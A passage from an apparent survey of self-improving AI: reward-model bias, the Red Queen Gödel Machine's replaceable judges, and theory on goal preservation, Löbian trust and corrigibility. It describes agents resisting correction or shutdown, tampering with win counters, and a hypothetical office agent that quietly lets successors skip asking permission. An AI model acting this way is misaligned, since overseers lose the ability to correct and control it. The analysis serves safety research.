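The bias arose because a comparison records which answer is better but not why. The reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as the quality, and scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. In further tests, using a reward model to pick the best of several answers also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and expressions of self-preservation.

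Hahm and colleagues report that iterated RLHF could not resolve the problem without lowering response quality. That trade-off makes sense when the bias and the quality occur together, because a reward model that penalises the keyword will also penalise most of the good answers. Matched pairs would separate the two, and GPT-4.1's verdicts on such pairs were in the right direction. But someone would first have to suspect the keyword, because outside labels correct only the faults that the comparisons can reveal.

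The strong link between bias and quality was artificial, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often training produces such a link by accident. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers similar in quality, the amplification disappeared.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (RQGM) adds replaceable evaluators to HGM's search, which rates agents by their descendants. The search changes the agents' code but not the underlying language model. Each entry in the archive is a workspace with several agents, such as one that writes scientific papers and one that reviews them. Another agent, the meta-agent, edits the code of all the agents, including its own, but cannot edit the code that runs the search and records the scores.

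The search runs in epochs, and one frozen reviewer decides which papers pass during each epoch. The search either creates a new workspace or tests an existing one on a single task. In most runs, it adds a workspace only when the archive holds no more than N^0.6 workspaces, where N is the number of tests so far. After 1,000 tests, the archive can hold about 63.

Every workspace contains a reviewer, so the search also produces new reviewers. It tests them on an anchor of 100 papers with known decisions, half of them acceptances, before any of them can grade the writers. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor.

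The competition uses a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the raw score. After S correct and F wrong verdicts, a reviewer's rating is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given those results. A challenger with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets a rating of about 0.64. A current reviewer with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73 and keeps its place, although its raw score is lower. If the challenger goes on to reach 90 out of 100, its rating rises to about 0.84 and it takes over.

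In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built the system, write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is better. The rule guards against lucky scores on a few papers, but it protects much less when both reviewers have judged all 100, because 81 correct verdicts then beat 80. The October paper proves a weaker guarantee, that if every accuracy estimate is within η of the truth, the new reviewer can be at most 2η worse than the old one. If estimates are within five points, a replacement could therefore lower accuracy by up to ten points.

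#### Erasing the old scores

After a replacement, the search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted nine of writer A's ten papers, and then a stricter reviewer takes over and accepts six of ten papers by a new writer, B. If the search kept the old scores, A would lead B nine to six, even though the new reviewer would accept only four of A's papers.

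The search keeps anchor results and software tests because they do not depend on the old reviewer. It also keeps the papers, and the new reviewer grades them if the search returns to their writer. In a control run that kept the old reviewer's scores, the ranking of workspaces barely changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. When the search erased those scores, the rankings changed more and did not return to the old order.

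#### Spacing the replacements

Grading old work again takes time, so the search allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, doubling each time. In a run of 12,288 tests, grading everything again at each of these points would add at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383

gradings. If the reviewer could change after every test, the total could reach about 75 million. The doubling also means that reviewers promoted late stay in place longest. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, because later reviewers should be better. It also gives a late mistake more influence, since a reviewer installed after 8,192 tests grades the last third of the run.

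### What the replacements achieved

The published results changed between July and October 2026. Most of the July figures below come from the blog post. The 9% figure for graders comes from the paper's first version, as quoted in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news item that calls the work preliminary. Unless otherwise stated in the table, the baseline is a similar search whose evaluators never change.

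| Task | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot programming tasks | Higher pass rate with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens | 71.7% against 69.9%, with the same saving |
| DeepSWE, longer software tasks | Not reported | 82.1% against 75.0% |
| Writing scientific papers | 1.78 to 1.86 times the acceptance rate | The same |
| Grading mathematical proofs | 9% higher accuracy | Higher accuracy at a third of the search cost |
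| Writing mathematical proofs | 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system | The same, but 4.03 against 4.08 without RQGM's own grader |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | Not reported | 0.365 against 0.306 |

The coding gains amount to only two or three tasks. DeepSWE has 28 held-out tasks, so 82.1% and 75.0% correspond to 23 and 21 solved tasks. On Polyglot's 166 held-out tasks, the difference is three. Each method's figure comes from one search, and a repeat could easily reverse leads this small.

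It is also unclear how much the changing code reviewer contributed to the DeepSWE result. The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, three of them before creating the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all patches, including 82% to 100% of those that failed the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* acknowledges that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer was better, but it arrived after the search had created the winning coder. On patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with the earlier reviewer's 85%, but only 47% of the correct ones, compared with 89%.

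Another explanation for the coding gains is that work on the reviewer improved the coder directly. Of the accepted code changes, 83% on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot affected parts that both agents use. Iacob and colleagues see this as efficient because one edit can improve both agents, but one edit can also give both the same fault. For example, if an edit made a file-reading tool skip the end of long files, the coder might miss an error there and the reviewer would miss it too.

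#### Papers and proofs

Paper writing has no software test, so the researchers had four AI reviewers grade 100 papers from each writer. The average acceptance rate was 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% for RQGM's best writer. One of the four reviewers came from RQGM itself. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so RQGM's best writer still leads by a factor of 1.7.

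This lead is much larger than those in coding, but only AI reviewers judged the papers, and they disagreed widely. One accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted only 5%.

RQGM's lead in proof writing depends on its own grader. Three AI graders, including RQGM's, scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems, each out of 7 points. RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33, and a hand-built system that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 4.07. Without RQGM's grader, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the prover then only matches the hand-built system. These averages imply that RQGM's grader gave the prover about 4.9 and the hand-built system about 4.05.

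That preference may reflect merit that the other two graders missed, since RQGM's grader was the most accurate of those compared in tests against human grades. But the prover developed under successive versions of this grader, and could have learned what it tends to overrate. Human marks for the same proofs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Even with all three graders, the lead of 0.26 is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.4. Without RQGM's grader, the prover still beat the one from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60.

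Further runs used other language models and left out parts of the method. When the paper reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer tell a better writer from a worse one. Among provers, the full method scored 3.60 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67) and the version without replacements scored 2.64 (1.74 to 3.55); the intervals overlap considerably. Replacing evaluators therefore seems to keep the signal informative for longer, but its effect on true quality remains uncertain.

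The robot experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers later put obstacles in its path and then widened them. They then tested the agents on jumping, which wasn't part of the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. This comparison at least has repeat runs. The new information came from people, who designed the obstacles.

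### When the score changes its meaning

Replacing an evaluator makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, a problem that Chen, Zhu and Zheng call *criterion drift*. Let r₁ be the old judge's score and r₂ the new judge's, and suppose the system changes from c to c′ at the same time. The reported change is

r₂(c′) − r₁(c) = [r₂(c′) − r₂(c)] + [r₂(c) − r₁(c)]

The first bracket compares the two systems under the same judge, and the second compares the two judges on the same system, so only the first measures improvement. Suppose the old judge accepts 60% of a writer's papers, and a new judge accepts 50% of the next writer's but would have accepted only 35% of the first writer's. The new writer is 15 points better by the new judge's standard, but the score falls by 10 points because the stricter judge lowers it by 25. With a more lenient judge, the score could rise while the writing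 got worse.

Having the new judge grade the old papers separates the two effects, but it doesn't show which judge is right, since the old judge might score the old writer higher. After several replacements, a system could end up worse by every judge's standard, like the assistant that lost both accuracy and clarity when its judges alternated.

RQGM handles part of this problem. Erasing old scores prevents the search from mixing two standards. To compare writers from different epochs, the researchers have the same panel grade the best writer of each epoch, rather than using the scores from those epochs. The anchor also puts the reviewers on a common scale, because each one judges the same papers with known decisions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that it does not put the writers on a common scale, since it contains no verdicts on their new papers.

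Many loops lack a common scale for comparing their evaluators. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator, grading criteria or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. An AI assistant did much of the classification, and people checked only part of it, so the counts are approximate.

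### What an anchor cannot teach

An anchor keeps an evaluator from drifting, but it also restricts what the evaluator can learn to value, where a fixed test would restrict the system itself. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in their July post that tying every replacement to fixed answers limits the evaluation to what those answers can already measure.

Suppose the human reviewers accepted five of the anchor's 100 papers despite errors in their statistics. A new AI reviewer that rejects those five and otherwise agrees with the human decisions scores 95. One that copies every human decision scores 100 and wins. Later reviewers tested on the same papers could at best tie with it, and a tie leaves the current reviewer in place. The anchor would then block reviewers that catch errors people miss, which is the improvement people most need from an AI reviewer.

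A good anchor score may also not carry over to new work. In the DeepSWE search, the code reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but the reviewers still accepted almost every failing patch the search produced. The anchor used patches by other models, with failing examples chosen to be nearly correct, so it tested a difficult distinction, but not on the patches the reviewers had to judge.

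Iacob and colleagues propose adding further objectives and keeping the anchor only as a safeguard. Their first attempt is meant to correct leniency towards AI-written papers, which the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. RQGM pools the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and scores its potential successors on rejecting those papers as well as on accuracy on the anchor.

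The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of those by RQGM's writers, so the earlier difference had almost disappeared. But its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the one from the fixed-evaluator search. It had also become too strict with human authors, since half of the human papers had actually been accepted.

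The pool puts pressure on the reviewer but adds no outside information about quality. The papers in it all count as deserving rejection, though no person has checked whether they do. Equal acceptance rates would be fair if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones. If they were worse, the new reviewer would still be too lenient towards them, and neither the pool nor the anchor would show it.

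## Agents that judge their successors by their own goals

In the loops described so far, developers chose the evaluator and decided how it could change. An older body of theory considers agents that can rewrite themselves and judge for themselves whether a rewrite is an improvement. Such an agent has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent uses this function as its evaluator and accepts a new version of itself if it expects that version to bring about outcomes with higher numbers. Most results in this field are proofs about idealised agents, not experiments.

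### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. If a random fault or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, its future self would work against everything it now wants. An agent that foresees this will refuse the change, but it will welcome changes that make it faster or better at learning.

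The argument has three premises:

1. The agent foresees how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour.
2. It scores those effects by its present goals, not by the goals it would have afterwards.
3. It can carry out the change accurately, so that the new version has the intended goals.

The argument also depends on the agent having consistent goals from the start. Omohundro defends this with an example from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling in circles, wasting time and energy. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such inconsistencies. But removing this one means dropping one of the three preferences, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. An agent's goals could therefore change considerably before it has a utility function to protect.

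Even an agent that judges by its present goals will sometimes choose to change them. Omohundro lists three such cases. An agent's utility function might reward it for storing a different function. A very large function might take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting the unused parts. The third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. If retaliating against an attacker would leave an agent worse off, it would not retaliate, and potential attackers would know this. If it adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets them see the change, they may never attack. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a similar bargain, in which criminal systems add respect for the law to their goals to avoid imprisonment. In both of these examples, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the original ones better.

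For today's systems, accuracy is probably the weakest premise. A program that stores its utility function in one file can copy that file into its successor, but whatever goals a language model has depend on its weights. Training can alter those goals in ways that nobody intended. For example, a model can pick up a preference from training on unrelated number sequences. A language model could therefore apply its present goals perfectly when choosing a successor and still end up with one that has different goals.

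### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent can also directly change its *policy*, the rule that picks its actions. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), reached when utility is 1 at every step.

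Let h(k) be everything that has happened in the world up to step k, and let u(k) be the agent's utility function at step k. An agent at step t could value an action in three ways:

- Hedonistic: E_same[Σ γ^(k−t) × u(k+1) applied to h(k)]
- Ignorant: E_same[Σ γ^(k−t) × u(t) applied to h(k)]
- Realistic: E_actual[Σ γ^(k−t) × u(t) applied to h(k)]

Each sum runs over all steps from t onwards. E_same is the average over futures in which the agent follows its present policy at every later step, and E_actual is the average over futures in which the agent follows whatever policy it has by then. A hedonistic agent scores each outcome by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks that new goals will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts its behaviour correctly.

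Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that can exploit a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The numbers below are made up to work out what each agent would do. The program plays one game per step, scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins 60% of its games. The switch would take effect after the current game, and the program would then win only 10%, because its moves would no longer affect its utility. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

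| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches goals because it expects its future self to be satisfied with anything. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident or damage its own circuits. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

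Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not modify itself, but he assumed that it makes a change only if it rates the change as strictly better than staying the same. Under that rule, even the ignorant agent would not modify itself, because it rates the two options equally. The 2016 proof holds however the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because these agents are defined as maximising the same quantity used to measure performance. Their proof is still useful because it shows what developers would have to build. Reinforcement learning could instead produce a hedonistic agent if the agent learns to maximise whatever score it will receive at each step.

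The proof also leaves a loophole, because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. Preserving the function therefore doesn't stop an agent from exploiting it. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of maximising reported wins, but it might tamper with the chess program to make the program report wins that never happened. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot that tries to maximise the number in an internal win counter, which it can do without playing. He thinks developers can avoid this by defining utility in terms of what happens in the world.

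A realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal just as it would a correct one. Suppose the developers wanted the chess program to win, but its utility function rewards the share of the opponent's pieces that it captures. The program captures 80% of them and wins 30% of its games. With a corrected function, it would capture 50% and win 60%. Refusing the correction is worth 8 by the present function and accepting it is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, so the agent refuses. If value were measured in wins, refusing would be worth only 3 and accepting would be worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7.

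Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out a related one. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually will want to stop learning and keep its provisional goals. Omohundro expects a chess robot to resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't play chess while off. In the simple model of inherited error, a perfect realistic agent corresponds to h = 1 with no new error, so its original deviation from the target neither fades nor grows. An agent that judged its successors by its overseer's wishes would at least have a reason to accept correction.

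### The Gödel machine

A realistic agent still needs a way to find out whether a rewrite will help. Schmidhuber's answer was to require a proof. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program whose initial code contains axioms (statements it takes as true) about its hardware, its own code and its utility function. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, adds that the axioms cover whatever is known about the environment. One part of the code, the proof searcher, works systematically through possible proofs, looking for a program and a proof that running it will increase utility. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the program, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

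The proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing to search. Suppose the machine's expected utility is 90 if it never changes, 95 if it makes a particular rewrite now, and 100 if it continues to search. The machine won't make the rewrite, even though it would improve on the current code. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because it would first have to prove that waiting for the larger one is not worthwhile.

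The same rule applies to a Gödel machine's goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. A Gödel machine is therefore a realistic agent in the sense used above, and it would preserve a badly written utility function.

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct. If they describe a memory chip as faultless and it occasionally flips a bit, a valid proof can still approve a harmful rewrite. The guarantee also covers only changes whose benefits the machine can prove. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That may be true of provable rewrites, but people often find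 useful changes without proving anything, and the Darwin Gödel Machine finds them by testing. Even with correct axioms, a proof requirement would reject most good changes along with all the harmful ones.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble justifying trust even in a copy of itself, although *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that systems will be more certain of their own commitment to their goals than of anyone else's. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the name *Löbian obstacle* for such an agent's inability to prove that its successors' conclusions are true. Researchers call agents that approve successors similar to themselves *tiling agents*, because the same design repeats like tiles on a floor.

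Suppose a parent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that would also act only when T proves an action safe. To approve the successor, the parent must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". This step looks trivial, since the parent relies on T for all its own decisions.

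The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T also proves. The parent can therefore trust a proof of safety only for actions it could already prove safe without that trust.

The proof uses a statement that refers to itself, much like the liar paradox. Let L be the statement "if T proves L, then φ is true", and suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". The following reasoning is then possible within T:

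1. Assume that T proves L.
2. T then also proves that it proves L, because a computer can check any finished proof.
3. Together, L and the fact that T proves L imply φ, so T proves φ.
4. By the supposition, φ is true.

These steps show that if T proves L, then φ is true. This is what L states, so T has proved L. By the same steps, T proves φ. The argument works for any φ, including "1 = 2" and "this harmful action is safe". A system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy would therefore prove every statement, true or false.

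The parent could still check each of the successor's decisions in advance, but then it would gain little from building a more capable successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose actions the parent can't predict. People trust a chess program in this way when they expect it to win without knowing which moves it will play.

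#### Attempts to get around it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 and showed technical ways to avoid it, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. The simplest way uses the fact that a stronger formal system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ adds the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after 100 generations the sequence has no weaker system left to approve. Another of their constructions leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that parent and successor can use the same written system.

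An agent that trusts its successors' proofs too little rejects obviously safe successors, but Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that an agent that assumes all those proofs are correct can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed and leaves it alone today. Every later version reasons in the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the *procrastination paradox*.

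In 2015, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection*. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered proof-based agents the best available model of reasoning about smarter successors. The usual alternative, an agent that maximises expected utility, would have to work out its successor's choices in advance, which violates the Vingean principle.

Demski and colleagues nevertheless pursue that alternative, starting from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. One version plans all its actions in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does and not on how it is built. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying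 because the agent has fixed its whole plan and never has to trust a later decision.

An agent that chooses one action at a time has to trust its later decisions, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would have paid $10. An agent with this problem would have a reason to rewrite itself.

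Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no such reason if coordination problems of this kind never arise. They admit that the result follows largely from this assumption, which amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They also propose weaker assumptions, one of which concerns how well the agent expects its later self to choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note, allows for small errors in predicting the later choice and finds that they carry over to the result without growing. This is encouraging, but the calculation covers only one modification, not a long chain of them.

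Some researchers also doubt that anyone needs to remove the obstacle soon. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests that developers could keep part of the learning algorithm fixed and still build very capable systems. Current improvement loops do this when they keep the scoring code outside the part the system can edit. The obstacle matters most for agents that may replace everything, including the system they use to reason about the replacement.

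### How small mistakes can grow

The proof that realistic agents keep their goals assumes that they always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when agents choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about their environment, or discount the future too heavily.

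Only the first of these imperfections can grow over time. Suppose an agent's initial policy costs it at most ε units of discounted utility, compared with the best possible policy. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, measured from that step, can then be as large as about

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

This is because the agent discounts later losses. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The initial policy is acceptable if this is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

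With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can gain is 10, so ε = 0.1 is a mistake of 1%. The possible loss grows by about 11% per step, reaching 0.8 by step 21 and 2.4 by step 31. From step 45, the agent may lose everything. For example, an agent that gains 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one might act well for 44 steps, then turn itself into a version that acts badly forever and gains nothing more. Discounted to the start, the later losses total 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowed 0.1.

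With heavier discounting, the failure can happen sooner. Given the same 1% mistake, an agent with γ = 0.5 could be worthless from step 8, while one with γ = 0.99 could not be worthless before step 460.

Self-modification is not strictly necessary for this failure, since a fixed program could also act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. Tětek and colleagues compare their agent with one that never modifies itself and stays within ε of the best choice in every situation it could reach. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because the agent can give up this property. The initial version gives distant steps so little weight that it has almost no reason to ensure its successors choose well.

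The worst-case loss from each of the other three imperfections stays constant, however many times the agent modifies itself. If the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, that loss is 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate a bad action by 0.01 and underrate a good one by the same amount. If its beliefs about what will happen next are off by up to one percentage point, the loss is at most about 1.65. In both cases the agent still chooses the best successor by its almost correct standard, so the error stays the same size from one version to the next.

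Discounting therefore does the most harm when agents also choose imperfectly. A perfect optimiser never accepts a worse successor, even if the faults would appear only in the distant future, but a slightly imperfect one may, because discounting makes the difference tiny in its own calculation.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would deteriorate this quickly. Their agent can modify itself in any way at any time, whereas a real one would have fewer opportunities. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour. They see their result as a further reason to study how people could keep the ability to make such corrections.

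## Agents that judge their successors by what their overseer wants

An agent that judges its successors by its own goals will pass on any mistake in those goals. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a corrigible agent instead judges its successors by whether they share its overseer's preferences, so a later generation can correct an earlier one's mistake.

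### Why a mistaken agent might want correction

Christiano describes what he calls act-based agents, which try to do what their overseer wants in the short term. Most overseers want to be able to inspect their AI, correct it and switch it off. When the overseer presses the off button, an act-based agent turns off because she wants it to. Omohundro's rule was that agents protect their goals, and he treated preferences about an agent's own utility function as an odd exception. Christiano expects this exception to be the normal case for powerful AI.

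He contrasts this with an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts her corrections only because they serve those values. If the agent's values differ even slightly from hers, a correction may move it away from what it wants, and the agent and overseer become adversaries.

Accepting correction is also different from seeking it. LessWrong's entry *Corrigibility* (2025) defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it. Under a stronger definition, the agent also helps with correction, for instance by rebuilding a broken shutdown button or avoiding changes to itself that might make it incorrigible. Christiano's argument needs something like the stronger definition, because an agent that only tolerates correction has no reason to build successors that seek it.

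An agent can see that its overseer would like to be understood better, even if it doesn't yet understand her well. Suppose it is 70% sure that it has read an instruction correctly, and it must choose between two designs for its successor. The first keeps the agent's current reading, and the second asks the overseer what she meant. Doing what she wants scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the time spent asking subtracts 0.05. Judged by what the overseer wants, the first design has an expected score of 0.7 and the second has 0.95. An agent that judged by its own reading would give the first design a score of 1, so it would never ask.

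Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Developers would then only have to get close enough to corrigibility, without specifying human values exactly. He compares an agent that has to preserve its goals exactly to someone walking along a balance beam, where any slip is final, and a corrigible agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead them back.

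Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. The agent judges successors by what the overseer wants, not by a stored copy of her wishes.
2. It can find out what she wants.
3. Its errors leave its wish to be corrected intact.
4. Corrections remove errors faster than new ones appear.

In the simple model of inherited error, this means the inherited share h is below 1, so the deviation settles at d/(1 − h) rather than zero, where d is the new error per round. Christiano also claims that corrigible agents become better aligned over time. That requires d to shrink as well, which might happen because more capable agents understand their overseer better.

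The basin must also be wide enough. Suppose an agent accepts correction only while its deviation is below 8, and let d = 1 and η = 0.5. With h = 0.8, the deviation settles at 5 and the agent remains corrigible. With h = 0.9, the deviation rises toward 10 and passes 8 in round 32. The agent then resists correction, h rises to 1 or more, and the deviation grows without limit. Both agents would have accepted every correction in the first 31 rounds.

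Christiano thinks that agents will find it fairly easy to predict what their overseer would object to. He argues that recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, and that developers will see early on whether their systems can make such predictions. He accepts that a learned predictor may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes to an agent would make it stop doing what its overseer wants. He hopes developers can design agents in which such changes are unlikely. He describes his argument as informal. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, warns that building an agent that does only what its supervisors want is much harder than it sounds.

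### One misreading in two places

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's office systems and designs its own replacement. Its overseer has told it to ask before acting, by which she means before doing anything hard to undo. In a typical month this covers 100 actions: 80 payments and deletions, 15 emails to customers, and 5 changes to the agent's own set-up, including the design of the next generation.

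In one version of the story, the agent doesn't think sending an email counts as acting, so it sends 15 emails without asking. But it does ask about its successor, and shows the overseer a list of the actions the successor will check with her. She sees that emails are missing and adds them. The second generation has a new misunderstanding and sends 5 automatic replies without asking. She corrects this misunderstanding in the same way. The third generation makes only one such mistake a month.

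In the other version, the agent asks before sending emails but treats changes to its own set-up as maintenance rather than as action. It makes only 5 mistakes a month, but one of them is designing its successor without asking. The overseer has approved every email for months, so the agent lets its successor send emails without asking, to save her time. The second generation applies the same reasoning to 30 small payments.

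| Generation | Actions taken without asking, if the agent overlooks emails | If it overlooks changes to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

The error that looked smaller in the first generation does far more damage by the third, because it affects the process that would have corrected it. The overseer may not notice, since she gets fewer questions from each generation and could easily conclude that the agent has learned what matters to her.

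The damage is still reversible, because the agent would restore the old rules if she told it to. She only has to find out some other way, for instance by reading the email records. The problem would be more serious if the agent no longer accepted correction.

### Overseers who want the wrong things

Even an agent that knows exactly what its overseer wants can go wrong if she wants the wrong things. Wei Dai (2022) argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that people can be mistaken about their own values. An overseer may give too much weight to the ideology of her time or prefer advisers who agree with her. She may also accept a new experience or a persuasive message from an AI without realising how it will change her. If her values are mistaken, the system she forms with her corrigible AI has the same mistaken values.

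In the model, an overseer with a fixed misconception is like a frozen judge with a constant bias. The outcome is worse if the system influences her. If the system selects the reports she reads, and she takes on 90% of its deviation as a result, h is 0.9 even for an agent that follows her wishes perfectly.

Dai's objection creates a dilemma for Christiano. In the long run, a corrigible AI leads to the right values only if people tend to correct their own mistakes about values, so human values must have a broad basin of attraction too. But then an AI that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong might also end up with the right ones, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

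One reply is that every successor of a corrigible agent refers back to the same people, whereas an agent that preserves its own goals makes a copy of a copy. For the whole chain to go wrong in the same way, the people would have to change, probably under the AI's influence. Another commenter thinks this could happen slowly and without deception. People's opinions depend partly on the society they grow up in, and AI will help shape that society. People at the time could approve of every step towards a future that people today would reject.

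Corrigibility might also keep options open, since an overseer who can still change her AI can correct her mistakes later. Dai doubts this, because an overseer who avoids counterarguments may never do so. With a value-learning AI, developers could at least examine the values it had learned, and might notice that something was wrong.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, guesses that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. He imagines a system that searches for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake. If it starts close enough to good reasoning, it may remove mistakes faster than it introduces them. Demski contrasts this with building each system from the current best guess about human values, which he compares to a random walk. This second approach corresponds to h = 1 with chance errors. Dai asked how likely people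 were to be careful enough, given that in 2022 at most three full-time-equivalent researchers studied the underlying questions in relation to AI risk.

### Drift in the wish to be corrected

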